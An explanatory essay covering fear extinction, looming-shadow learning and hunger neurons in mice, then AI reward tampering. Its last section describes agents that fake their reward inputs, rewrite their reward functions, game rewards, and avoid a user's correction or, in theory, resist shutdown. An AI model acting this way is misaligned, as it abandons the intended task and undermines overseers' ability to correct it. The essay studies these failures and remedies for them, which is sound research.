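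*Dopamine D2/3 receptors and functional connectivity during fear extinction* reports that in people, an unexpectedly missing shock activates the VTA and parts of the cerebellum, and that this response shrinks as extinction proceeds. Dopaminergic drugs seem to have smaller effects in people than the mouse experiments might suggest, according to *Dopaminergic drugs modulate fear extinction-related processes in humans, but effects are mild*. Measurement may account for some of the difference. The shocks in human experiments are rarely strong enough to make anyone freeze, so researchers rely on bodily signs such as heart rate and the skin's electrical conductance.

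### Learning to ignore a looming shadow

A mouse flees when a dark disc expands overhead. The circuit responsible runs from the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that receives signals from the eyes, to the periaqueductal gray (PAG), which also helps suppress pain. This circuit can trigger an escape without the cortex. In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) studied how mice learn to ignore the disc.

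The experiment used a long arena with a shelter at one end. Mice that could reach the shelter often kept running to it through many shadows and several sessions, perhaps because a mouse that hides does not learn that the shadow is harmless. The team therefore blocked the way with a barrier and showed the mice shadows of increasing contrast. When the team then removed the barrier and showed six to ten shadows at full contrast, the trained mice rarely fled.

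The team also silenced a group of higher visual areas, parts of the cortex that do more than basic visual processing. This made no difference to escape in untrained mice. Silencing the areas during training prevented learning, so the mice still fled afterwards. When the areas were silenced after training, the mice kept ignoring the shadow. Mice need these areas to learn the new behavior but not to carry it out, which suggests that the memory is stored elsewhere.

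The plasticity turned out to be in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a small region next to the thalamus that consists mostly of inhibitory cells. The Transmitter's *Subthalamic plasticity helps mice squelch innate fear responses* contrasts it with the usual sites of fear memory, such as the amygdala, hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. In earlier work from Hofer's laboratory, *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior* (Fratzl, Koltchev and colleagues, 2021) found that stimulating the vLGN abolished escape and that suppressing it lowered the threshold for escape.

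In the new study, learning required the connection from the higher visual areas to the vLGN, but not their connection to the colliculus or the connection from the primary visual cortex to the vLGN. When the team silenced the vLGN in trained mice, the mice fled from the shadow again, and when the silencing stopped they went back to ignoring it. The escape circuit could therefore still respond after training. Stimulating the vLGN cells that receive input from the higher visual areas stopped untrained mice from fleeing.

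Mederos and colleagues propose that learning works by weakening the inhibition that vLGN cells receive from neighboring cells. During training, signals from the cortex and probably the eyes make the vLGN cells release endocannabinoids, the body's own cannabis-like molecules. These cause a lasting drop in the inhibitory transmitter that the neighboring cells release. The vLGN cells then respond more strongly to the shadow and inhibit the colliculus, so the mouse stays where it is.

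Several experiments support this account. Drugs that blocked the production of endocannabinoids in the vLGN, or the receptor they act on, prevented learning. A drug that activated the receptor there stopped untrained mice from fleeing, and the effect lasted a long time. In brain tissue from trained mice, the relevant cells received inhibitory currents less often but at the same strength, which suggests that the transmitter was released less often. Endocannabinoids are also necessary for extinguishing learned fear, but the team thinks the two kinds of learning probably use different circuits.

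In *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, repeated harmless shadows produced a lasting decline in mice's defensive reactions and in the responses of the colliculus and PAG. When the researchers then paired the shadow with a shock, the defensive behavior quickly returned, but the colliculus and PAG responses did not. The renewed fear depended on a group of hippocampal cells that the original reaction had not needed. The shadow had apparently become a learned danger signal, as a tone can, and could now cause fear by another route without reactivating the innate one.

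### Where each kind of learning acts

In the simplified circuit g(x + P − θ), a tone adds nothing to the innate threat signal x and acts only through P, the learned estimate. Suppose g = 1, θ = 3 and the tone raises P to 5. The output is 2 and the mouse freezes. Extinction leaves the circuit's own settings, g and θ, unchanged but adds a safety estimate of −4, so P falls to 1, the output drops below zero and the mouse does not react. Back in the original room, the settings are still the same, but the safety estimate shrinks to −1, so P rises to 4 and the mouse freezes again.

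The shadow produces a strong innate signal, say x = 6, without any learned estimate. With θ = 3 and P = 0, the output is 3 and the mouse flees. If training raises θ to 7, the output falls below zero even though the eyes receive the same image. It makes sense to put this change in the threshold because Fratzl found that suppressing the vLGN makes escape easier. One could also describe it as a reduction in x, since the vLGN acts on the colliculus, where the visual signal arrives.

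A changed threshold should persist even if the animal's beliefs change. The mice did keep their new behavior when the team silenced the visual areas they had needed to learn it. But the team silenced only those areas, so the behavior may still depend on what the rest of the brain has learned.

Extinguishing the fear of a tone fits Byrnes's model because it changes the forecast and leaves the innate circuit alone. The case of the shadow is harder to fit. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes was sure that learning in the cortex helps people overcome an innate fear of spiders, perhaps by calling up a feeling of safety just as the reaction begins. He was less sure of his other suggestion, a rule by which an innate circuit would weaken its own reaction.

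Hofer's mice look like an example of such a rule, but they could not learn without part of the cortex, whereas Byrnes's version needed only innate signals of danger and safety. In engineering terms, a learned system in the mouse has access to one of the settings of a hard-wired circuit.

A defender of the two-part model can reply that the rule for changing the setting is innate. The genome may specify that the inhibition of certain vLGN cells weakens when a certain cortical input coincides with a looming shadow. The vLGN would then store something like one adjustable number for one inborn trigger, and would not need to represent anything the cortex had learned.

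Researchers could test this reply by training mice to ignore the shadow in one arena and flee from it in another, then silencing the cortex and hippocampus. If the mice still behaved differently in the two arenas, the subcortical circuit would be storing the kind of learned content that the model assigns to the Learning Subsystem.

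## Why do hunger neurons respond before food is eaten?

Once a mouse has learned to ignore a looming shadow, the change seems to last, but expectation can also change an innate signal for only a few minutes. When a hungry mouse sees or smells food, a group of hunger neurons in its hypothalamus goes quiet within seconds, before it eats. The neurons stay quiet if the mouse then eats and become active again if it can't.

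The best explanation is that the neurons first respond to a prediction of the meal. Signals from the gut follow within minutes, and the neurons stay quiet only if calories have arrived.

### What AgRP neurons do

Hunger neurons are also called AgRP neurons, after agouti-related peptide, one of the substances they release. They lie in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, and so belong to what Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem. They become more active as an animal goes without food. Activating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously, and silencing or destroying them makes a mouse almost stop eating. Neighboring cells called POMC neurons become active when the animal has plenty of energy, and they reduce eating.

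In a critique of a theory that treats the whole brain as a set of thermostats, Byrnes describes how AgRP neurons are wired. Ghrelin, a hormone from the empty stomach, excites them, while peptide YY from a full gut and leptin from fat cells inhibit them. Their fibres reach parts of the brainstem that control pain tolerance and heat production, because a starving animal is better off looking for food than resting an injury or keeping warm. They also affect motivation by making hunger feel bad and eating feel good. Byrnes calls this feedback control, but he doubts that the system has, as a thermostat does, a fixed target and a component that measures the distance from it.

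Until 2015, most researchers thought AgRP neurons responded gradually to hormones and nutrients in the blood. They often compared these neurons to the eye's light-sensitive cells, the first stage of a sensory system. On that view, an animal could quiet its hunger signal only by eating.

### Quiet before the first bite

In *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015) gave the AgRP neurons of mice a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. When ten mice received a pellet of chow after an overnight fast, the signal fell by 37%. Nearly two-thirds of the fall came in the first 20 seconds, and 96% came before the first bite.

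A rubber stopper about the size of the pellet had little effect on the signal, as did chow when the mice were not hungry. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54% in fasted mice and by 24% even in mice that had eaten freely. Injecting mice with ghrelin raised the signal by 71%. Without food, the rise lasted until recording ended, but a pellet of chow reversed much of it within seconds.

The glow is an average over many neurons, so it could hide cells that behave differently. Mandelblat-Cerf, Ramesh and colleagues (2015), in *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, instead recorded electrical spikes from single neurons. In mice that could eat whenever they liked, AgRP neurons fired about 1.4 times a second in the morning, after the night's feeding, and 7.6 times a second in the afternoon. In hungry mice that had learned to lick a spout for liquid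 food, firing fell around the time the spout and the food appeared and stayed lower throughout the meal.

Their results suggest a smaller change than Chen's. During the meal the neurons still fired more than in well-fed mice, so the sight of food had not removed the hunger signal entirely. Across the 22 AgRP neurons in this experiment, the drop in average firing rate was not statistically significant, probably because the cells started at very different rates. The drop was clearer when the team compared each cell with its own earlier firing.

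The size of the fall in hunger neuron activity also predicts how much a mouse will eat. *Dynamics of Gut-Brain Communication Underlying Hunger* (Beutler, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that the fall when chow appeared accounted for 36% of the variation in how much mice ate over the next 20 minutes. Mice made ill with a bacterial toxin had a fall of 13% and ate 0.10 grams, compared with 35% and 0.57 grams in healthy mice.

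Some of the mice had already received food through a tube, so they were less hungry. Less hunger could both shrink the response and reduce the meal, which weakens the link between the two as evidence for a forecast. The peanut butter result is better evidence because equally hungry mice responded more to the richer food.

### When the calories do not come

A hungry diner feels relief when a waiter comes out of the kitchen with a tray, and feels hungry again when the waiter takes it to another table. Neuroscience News' *Shutting Off Hunger's Alarm System* uses this example to introduce research on what keeps AgRP neurons less active.

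Beutler and colleagues showed fasted mice caged chocolate that they could see and smell but not eat. AgRP neuron activity was 20% below its starting level after five minutes but only 7% below after 20 minutes, although the chocolate was still there. When the mice then received chocolate they could eat, activity fell by 29% and was still down 25% after 20 minutes. It stayed low even after the researchers took the chocolate away.

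Chen's earlier experiments supported the same conclusion. The smell of hidden peanut butter lowered hunger neurons' activity by about 12%, and the effect disappeared within eight minutes. When the team removed a chow pellet after two minutes, activity recovered far more slowly than it had fallen. The time constant, the time for about 63% of a change to happen, was 15 seconds for the fall and 258 seconds for the recovery.

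These results could mean that the neurons need evidence of calories to stay quiet. But the mouse may also have realized that the cage would not open and stopped expecting a meal, without any signal from the gut.

To isolate the gut's role, Beutler's team pumped food straight into the stomachs of fasted mice, bypassing sight, smell and taste. A liquid diet lowered the activity of AgRP neurons by 15% within five minutes and by 25% ten minutes after the pumping stopped. Water had no effect, so filling the stomach was not enough to quiet the neurons. Glucose, fat and protein all lowered activity, and larger doses lowered it more. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, had no effect. Food pumped into the stomach also quieted the neurons in mice that were not hungry, whereas the sight of chow did not.

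The signal that inhibits AgRP neurons appears to come from the gut rather than from sugar in the blood. Injecting glucose into the abdomen kept blood sugar high for at least 30 minutes but lowered AgRP activity only briefly. Injections of serotonin, cholecystokinin and peptide YY, which the gut releases after a meal, each lowered AgRP activity. Cholecystokinin had its strongest effect after about three minutes and peptide YY after about 23. Leptin acted only over hours.

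*Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals Are the Primary Regulators of AgRP Neuron Activity* (2017) reaches the same conclusion from separate experiments. It describes a quick, short-lived signal from the senses and a slower, lasting one that depends on calories. It reports that nutrients are necessary and sufficient for a lasting drop in AgRP neuron activity.

### How the forecast reaches the neurons

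A drop within seconds is too quick to come from digestion, so the signal almost certainly travels through nerves. Garfield, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic GABAergic afferent modulation of AgRP neurons*, found one route. Inhibitory cells in the dorsomedial nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, send fibres to the AgRP neurons and become active as soon as food is available. Researchers know less about where these cells get their information.

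At least some of the forecast is learned. The spout in Mandelblat-Cerf's experiment had no natural connection with food, but the neurons responded to it after training. When Chen's team first gave mice chocolate, the neurons took about 40 seconds to respond. By the fourth trial, they took 17 seconds. According to *Nutritive, Post-ingestive Signals*, a single experience of a food's nutritional value can train the quick response.

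Some of the response may still be innate. Mice that had never eaten chocolate apparently recognized it as food, although they could have generalized from other foods with similar smells. The immediate response to chow is weaker evidence of innateness, because laboratory mice eat chow all their lives.

### Why the signal falls so early

Chen and colleagues suggest that the early drop in AgRP neuron activity stops the search for food. When active, these neurons make a mouse explore and work for food, which is no longer useful when a meal is in front of it. In a later review, *Making sense of the sensory regulation of hunger neurons*, Chen and Knight (2016) describe the drop as a reset of the neurons before any food has been eaten.

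That leaves the question of why the mouse still eats. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, researchers stimulated AgRP neurons and stopped before the mice had access to food. As little as one minute of stimulation made the mice eat more afterwards, and after 30 to 60 minutes they ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Hunger seems to have a lasting effect on other circuits, which keeps the animal eating after the AgRP neurons go quiet. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes this effect to neuropeptide Y, another substance the neurons release.

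The drop may also help the animal learn. Neuroscience News' *AGRP Neurons Make it Hard To Stick to a Diet* describes a third study from 2015, by Betley, Sternson and colleagues. Mice avoided stimulation of these neurons and came to prefer flavors and places paired with inhibiting them. If AgRP activity is unpleasant, a cue that silences it brings relief, which gives the animal a reason to seek out that cue again. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* also links briefly inhibiting the neurons to better learning.

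Other experiments suggest that high AgRP activity matters for learning too. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* found that stimulating these neurons strengthened the response of dopamine neurons to food cues. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* reports that mice that had lost most of their AgRP neurons soon after birth were worse at finding hidden food from learned cues, but learned normally in a water maze and in fear conditioning. Perhaps hunger makes food cues more important, and the drop in AgRP activity marks the cue that led to food.

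If a hungry mouse feels relief when its hunger neurons go quiet, it could in principle get that relief by staring at food, much as the robot earned reward from a photograph of a clean table. The relief would not last, because the neurons become active again unless the mouse eats. Chen and colleagues suggest that mice learn from experience that hunger returns unless they eat the food they find, and so come to connect finding food with eating it.

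### A forecast first, then a check

Of the animal examples, this one is closest to the two modes in Byrnes's model. The innate circuit first relies on a forecast, and several minutes later information from the gut replaces that forecast.

Byrnes models the output S as a weighted average of direct evidence G and forecast P, S = wG + (1 − w)P. Let S, G and P be percentage changes in AgRP activity. For the caged chocolate, P is −20 and G is 0, since no calories have arrived. At five minutes w is close to 0, so S is about −20. An output of −7 at 20 minutes would require w = 0.65, because 0.35 × −20 = −7. If the mouse had also begun to give up on the chocolate, P would be closer to 0 and a smaller w would give the same output.

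With chocolate that the mouse can eat, the forecast P is about −29. If the calories alone would produce about −25, as the liquid diet did, the output stays between −25 and −29 whatever the weight, so the change from forecast to evidence is barely visible.

Seeing chocolate can quiet hunger neurons for several minutes, but they stay quiet only if calories reach the gut. This delayed check limits the effect of a false expectation, and an AI designer could use one for the same reason.

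According to *Negative feedback control of hunger circuits by the taste of food*, the stomach empties slowly, which limits how quickly the intestine can sense nutrients. A balanced meal typically takes four to six hours to leave a person's stomach, according to *Neural and hormonal mechanisms of appetite regulation during eating*. Some gut signals begin much sooner, but an animal that relied on gut signals alone would keep searching for food after it had found some.

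However, the recordings do not show that the circuit changes the weights. The sight of food might send a signal that fades by itself, while calories send a separate signal that lasts. Adding the two signals would produce much the same curves without the neurons ever comparing the forecast with the outcome. That comparison could happen elsewhere, where the animal learns which foods contain calories. Researchers could test this by giving mice a familiar food with its calories removed. If the signal fades by itself, the neurons should recover at the same rate as with caged food. If the gut's evidence overrides the forecast, they should recover faster once some of the food reaches the intestine.

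### Belief and appetite in people

Researchers can't record AgRP neurons in people as they do in mice, so the evidence on human appetite comes mostly from hormones, ratings and the amount people eat. In the best-known study, *Mind Over Milkshakes* (2011), Crum, Corbin and colleagues gave 46 people the same 380-calorie milkshake twice, a week apart. One label described it as an "indulgent" 620-calorie shake and the other as a "sensible" 140-calorie one.

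The participants had fasted overnight, and the researchers measured ghrelin in their blood at 20, 60 and 90 minutes. The participants read and rated the label between the first two samples and drank the shake soon after the second. Ghrelin fell more steeply after the "indulgent" shake, as it would after a larger meal, and the difference in the overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Crum told MPR News' *Mind over milkshake* (2014) that the drop was about three times as large.

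This evidence is modest because the p value is close to the usual cutoff of 0.05 and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. Every shake had the same calories, so the study can't show how much belief matters compared with food. The labels made no reliable difference to ghrelin before the participants drank (p = 0.34), so the study doesn't show an effect like the early drop in mice. The labels didn't change reported hunger either, but the researchers asked about it ten minutes before each blood sample and may have missed a later change.

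WBUR's *Mindset Can Boost Metabolism?* (2014) questioned the popular claim that thinking of food as a treat could reduce later hunger and burn more calories. Crum's team did not measure later eating or calorie burning.

Older experiments that Crum and colleagues cite give better evidence that expectation affects eating. When people believed that a snack was high in calories, they generally reported feeling fuller and ate less afterwards, and the actual calories made little difference. People who were trying to limit their eating often ate more instead, perhaps because they thought they had already broken their diet. Expectation can therefore change how much a person eats without working through a hunger hormone.

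If the milkshake result is right, the body's check on the forecast may not be fully independent. Ghrelin excites AgRP neurons, so a belief that lowers ghrelin would change some of the bodily evidence along with the forecast. But Beutler's experiments suggest that much of the evidence after a meal comes from serotonin, cholecystokinin and peptide YY, which Crum's team did not measure. Even if belief affects ghrelin, these other signals could still reflect how much food had arrived.

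### Dieting, obesity and anorexia

This check is part of why dieting is hard. Looking at food or eating something sweet without calories should quiet AgRP neurons only briefly, and a small meal should quiet them less than a large one. Leptin, which inhibits the neurons more slowly, also falls as a person loses fat. If AgRP activity feels as unpleasant to people as it seems to feel to mice, dieters must endure it for months. But the mouse experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they can't show how the neurons behave during a long diet.

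Hunger neurons can also become less sensitive to food. *Obesity causes selective and long-lasting desensitization of AgRP neurons to dietary fat* reports that in mice that became obese on a high-fat diet, these neurons responded less to the sight of food, to hormones and to nutrients in the stomach. The weakened response to fat persisted as the mice lost weight. *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* reports that a high-sugar diet weakens only the response to glucose.

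That study also found that drugs acting on the receptors for two gut hormones, GIP and GLP-1, quickly inhibited AgRP neurons in mice, so the check can be influenced from outside. Similar drugs have changed the treatment of obesity in people, and part of their effect may come from imitating the signals that normally follow a meal. A patient who takes one can deliberately change her own hunger signal, which she could not do just by expecting to feel full.

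Anorexia nervosa is harder to explain. According to *The Ghrelin-AgRP Neuron Nexus in Anorexia Nervosa*, destroying AgRP neurons in adult mice makes the mice eat much less and lose weight quickly, while destroying them soon after birth has little effect, probably because the developing brain compensates. Losing hunger signals can therefore starve an adult animal, but people with anorexia usually have high levels of ghrelin, a hormone that signals a need for food. Their AgRP neurons may respond poorly to ghrelin, or may respond normally while a learned fear of gaining weight makes eating seem worse than hunger. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right without recordings from patients.

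## When does an artificial agent gain by corrupting its reward inputs?

When a hungry mouse wrongly expects a meal, its gut soon corrects the expectation, but nothing would have corrected the reward of the robot that held a photograph of a cleared table in front of its camera.

An artificial agent gains by corrupting its reward inputs when its actions can change how the world appears to the reward function, the change earns more reward than doing the task would, and the agent chooses its actions to maximize the reward it receives. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) formally analyzes this problem and agent designs that remove the incentive to tamper. It distinguishes the observed reward, the number the agent gets, from the intended reward, which would encourage the agent to do the task its designer had in mind.

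### Tampering and gaming

Reward-function tampering changes the reward function itself, its output or the process that updates it. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent rewarded for its score could use the bug to set the score arbitrarily high. Everitt and colleagues put a 1954 experiment in the same category. Rats in that experiment pressed a button to stimulate their own brains through an electrode and forgot to eat or sleep.

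Reward-input tampering leaves the reward function unchanged but alters how its inputs depend on the world, beyond the range its designer intended. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that stops driving once it finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination. Hiding information can work as well as falsifying it, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) models a small case of each, one with a falsified report and one with a hidden observation.

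An agent can game its reward without tampering with its sensors or its program. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) mentions a robot whose designer wants it to explore, and so rewards it for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. The robot soon learns to turn in circles, which earns the reward without the exploration the designer wanted.

Researchers define gaming differently. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats it as a form of reward hacking separate from tampering, while Everitt and colleagues call input tampering a special case of it. The narrower definition, which excludes tampering, is more useful to engineers because gaming and tampering need different remedies. A tamper-proof sensor would have prevented the car's behavior but not the robot's circling.

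The phrase "beyond the range its designer intended" is also needed, because a robot changes what its camera records whenever it turns its head, and nobody would call that tampering. The photograph of the cleared table changed the relation between the image and the plates, which were the part of the world that mattered for the task, but the camera still recorded whatever was in front of it. To tell that the robot had tampered with anything, someone would need to know what the image was for as well as the physics of the room.

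### The path that bypasses the task

The formal model of input tampering has four parts:

1. At each time step t the world is in a state S_t, which includes the positions of the plates.
2. The reward function does not have access to S_t. It reads an observation O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t), where the observation parameter Θ_t describes how the facts that matter for the task show up in the observation. One value of Θ_t might stand for a clear lens and another for a lens with a photograph over it.
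3. The reward depends on the observation. In the simplest case, R_t = R(O_t).
4. The agent's action A_t affects the next state S_{t+1}, and it may also affect the next observation parameter Θ_{t+1}.

An action can therefore raise the reward by two routes. If the robot carries the plates to the kitchen, the influence runs A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂. If it holds up the photograph, the influence runs A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂. The designer wants the robot to use only the route through the state S₂, but both routes give the same reward.

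A causal influence diagram shows such routes. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximize, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram of this kind with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable X if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. The agent has such an incentive when its reward would differ if its decision could influence X separately from everything else.

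Half of the proof is simple. If no chain runs from the decision to X, the agent can't change X, and if no chain runs from X to the reward, changing X can't change the reward. Either way, the agent has no incentive to influence X, however strong each effect is.

A chain makes an incentive possible but does not prove that one exists. An arrow from X to Y means only that Y may depend on X. Everitt, Carey and colleagues show that for any chain, some choice of numbers creates an incentive, but the numbers in a particular system may not. For example, an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state.

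Proving that an incentive exists requires comparing rewards. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this for an agent that can rewire itself to receive a fixed reward forever. If that reward is larger than any it could earn legitimately, the agent gains more by tampering than by any honest plan. Causal diagrams also can't show which of two incentives is stronger, and whoever draws one must already know what causes what. Engineers are better placed than neuroscientists to draw them, because many of the arrows follow from the engineers' own design.

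A diagram is still a useful design tool. *Agent Incentives* gives the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, as intended, but they also affect the user's opinions, which then affect clicks. The system might therefore gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. The paper proposes instead rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Changing the real user's opinions then earns nothing, provided that the model predicts what the original user would have clicked, not what a user changed by earlier posts would click.

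The same reasoning applies to gaming. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws diagrams for reward functions that learn from people's judgements of written answers. Such a function can learn to reward features that don't make an answer better, such as length. The unwanted arrow then lies inside the reward function, and the paper's method is meant to remove it by separating relevant features from irrelevant ones.

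### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a small grid. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four squares above and to the right of it, and the reward function takes the same four squares as input. At each step the reward is the number of diamonds in the latest view of the goal area.

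The grid also has two special squares. Stepping on one adds a fake diamond to one of the four squares in the agent's view, and stepping on the other adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare these fakes to pictures that the agent tapes over part of its camera lens. The fakes stay in view wherever the agent goes. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear and its view is clear again.

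The grid contains one real diamond. The agent gets the most reward by stepping on the special square until fake diamonds fill its view, then walking to the goal area. The reward function counts four diamonds there, although the agent has delivered none.

Whether tampering earns more reward than honest work depends on how long the agent has. Suppose an honest agent needs 4 steps to deliver the real diamond and then earns 1 per step, while a tampering agent needs 12 steps to prepare and then earns 4 per step. After 14 steps, the honest agent has earned 10 and the tampering agent 8. After 20 steps, the totals are 16 and 32. The diagram, including the path through Θ, is the same for both durations, but tampering earns more only over the longer one.

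### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau had earlier studied a more abstract form of the problem. They defined a delusion box as any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. The environment produces an observation oᵉ, the box applies a function d, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). The agent chooses d as part of its action, and at the start d changes nothing.

Ring and Orseau asked which agents would use a delusion box, which lets an agent alter its own inputs. They assumed ideal agents that consider every computable environment consistent with their experience, so the results concern what an agent would gain by using the box, not whether a real program could work that out.

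Their reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 along with other information, and it can use the box, if it exists, to set the reward to 1. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it would earn without using the box. Trying to use the box is worth at least p, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists. Ignoring it is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p), because the agent earns at most 1 if there is no box. Trying to use the box is therefore worth more when p is above 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that earns 0.5 on average will switch by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists, and one that earns 0.9 will switch by the time it is 91% sure. These thresholds are upper limits, so either agent may switch sooner.

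Agents that don't receive a reward signal can also gain by using the box. An agent that scores its own observations against a goal can use it to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as success. An agent that tries to predict its inputs can use it to make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it can't learn anything about the world from observations it wrote itself.

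Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. This would solve the problem, but an agent that cares only about learning has no particular reason to do a task such as clearing a table.

They then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. The reinforcement-learning agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is to keep its program intact, because only a change to its program can interrupt its maximum reward. They show this for a special case, in which the only alternative program is a simple one that always earns zero reward and the agent can still observe its surroundings while it fakes its reward. If the result holds more widely, a tampering agent would have a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

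### Shared and separate senses

An agent that corrupts its own observations loses information, so tampering can leave it worse off. In the diagram, the observation feeds directly into the reward, but it also informs the agent's next action, which affects later rewards.

Suppose a robot earns 0.6 per step by working honestly for 100 steps, or 60 in total. If it covers its only camera with a photograph, it earns 1 per step but has a 5% chance at each step of falling down the stairs and earning nothing more. Its expected total is then about 20, so it earns more by working honestly. If the reward function instead reads a second camera that the robot does not use, the robot can cover that one, still see the stairs, and earn 100.

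Everitt and colleagues therefore expect the incentive to corrupt reward inputs to be stronger when the agent and the reward function use separate sensors. Ring and Orseau's agents differ in the same way. The reinforcement-learning agent changes only the reward in its observation, whereas the goal-seeking and predicting agents must replace everything they observe. Ring and Orseau think these two are more like human drug users, who also lose touch with their surroundings.

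An agent has less incentive to corrupt its reward inputs when it uses the same senses to act, but some incentive remains. In the grid, an agent with four fake diamonds can stand still in the goal area, where it no longer needs to see.

This seems to conflict with the mouse, whose hunger circuit is better protected because it has a separate check in the gut. But a separate sensor protects the signal only if the agent can't easily influence that sensor. A mouse has few ways to get calories into its gut without eating, but a robot with arms can cover a second camera. In the diagram, a path runs from action to observation parameter for the second camera but not for the gut.

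### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The reward function in the grid can't distinguish fake diamonds from real ones because its only input is the agent's latest view. One remedy is to compute the reward from everything the agent has seen and done so far, so that R_t = R(O₁, A₁, …, O_t). The function's input would then include the agent's four steps onto the special square.

In principle this is enough. If a fixed rule involves no chance, an agent's history shows whether the agent has followed it. So if any such rule reliably completes the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that rule. In the grid, this function rewards an agent that takes one step up, walks right and then stops, and gives nothing to an agent that detours to the special square.

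Everitt and colleagues admit that this solution is perhaps impractical. An engineer who knew exactly what the agent should do at every step could program it directly instead of training it. Engineers want a reward function that recognizes a finished task however the agent completed it, and such a function is hard to write when the agent can influence the evidence. The table-clearing program could use its stored images to withhold reward whenever a photograph comes into view. But the robot might then learn to dim the lights first, and the engineer would need another rule.

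The observations must also contain some information about the task. If the camera never points at the table, its full recording is no help. A reward function can use the agent's belief state instead of the full history, but then it must interpret that state correctly.

A history-based reward offers no protection if the agent replaces the reward function, because the old function no longer computes the reward.

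### Judging the future with the present function

While designing the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a different remedy for changes to the reward function. The agent predicts what will happen under each plan and scores every predicted outcome with its current reward function.

Let R_k be the reward function at step k. A standard agent tries to maximize R_{k+1}(S_{k+1}) + R_{k+2}(S_{k+2}) + …, which scores each state with the reward function at that step. The agent can raise this sum by changing the later functions. An agent that uses Schmidhuber's remedy instead maximizes R_k(S_{k+1}) + R_k(S_{k+2}) + …. R_k is already fixed when the agent decides, so switching to a function that gives higher rewards later adds nothing to the total.

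*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that makes its reward function always return 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, the maximum discounted total reward is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that evaluates future outcomes with whatever reward function it will have at that point expects the full 10 from typing the command, so it types the command.

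Now suppose the agent scores the future with its present reward function, which rewards it for winning. After the command, its later self would receive 1 for any move and have no reason to play well, so the present function might value that future at only 1. If the agent expects to earn 6 by playing on, the command scores lower, and the agent keeps playing chess.

Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that such an agent has an optimal plan that leaves its function alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that all of its optimal plans do so, apart from changes that make no difference to how well it acts. This holds only if the agent can predict how a change would affect its later behavior. An agent that assumes its present policy will always choose its actions is indifferent to changing itself, and might do so by accident.

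This protection also makes the agent resist changes that its designers want. Everitt and colleagues show this in another version of the grid, where the initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function so that it rewards diamonds. The agent can also reach two squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. If an agent instead judges the future by its current reward function and foresees the correction, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

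One solution is to make the agent plan as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions, even though this is false. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user or touch the squares, so in the grid it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds. The 2016 paper treated a similar false assumption as a flaw that could lead an agent to damage itself. The 2021 paper makes the assumption deliberately and leaves designers to choose between an agent that protects its reward function from accidents and one that lets people change it. The second kind of agent can also waste effort because its function may change at any time. For example, it may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out again.

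In another approach, the agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a harmless policy from the start, and then pursues that function. Pressuring the user doesn't help the agent, because the prediction assumes it applied no pressure. It might still use unwelcome means to learn what would have happened, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

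*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a test for the opposite fault, a goal that rewards its own replacement. The test caps the value of any future in which the goal changes at what that future would be worth if the goal stayed the same. If the cap alters which actions are best, the agent was gaining from the goal change.

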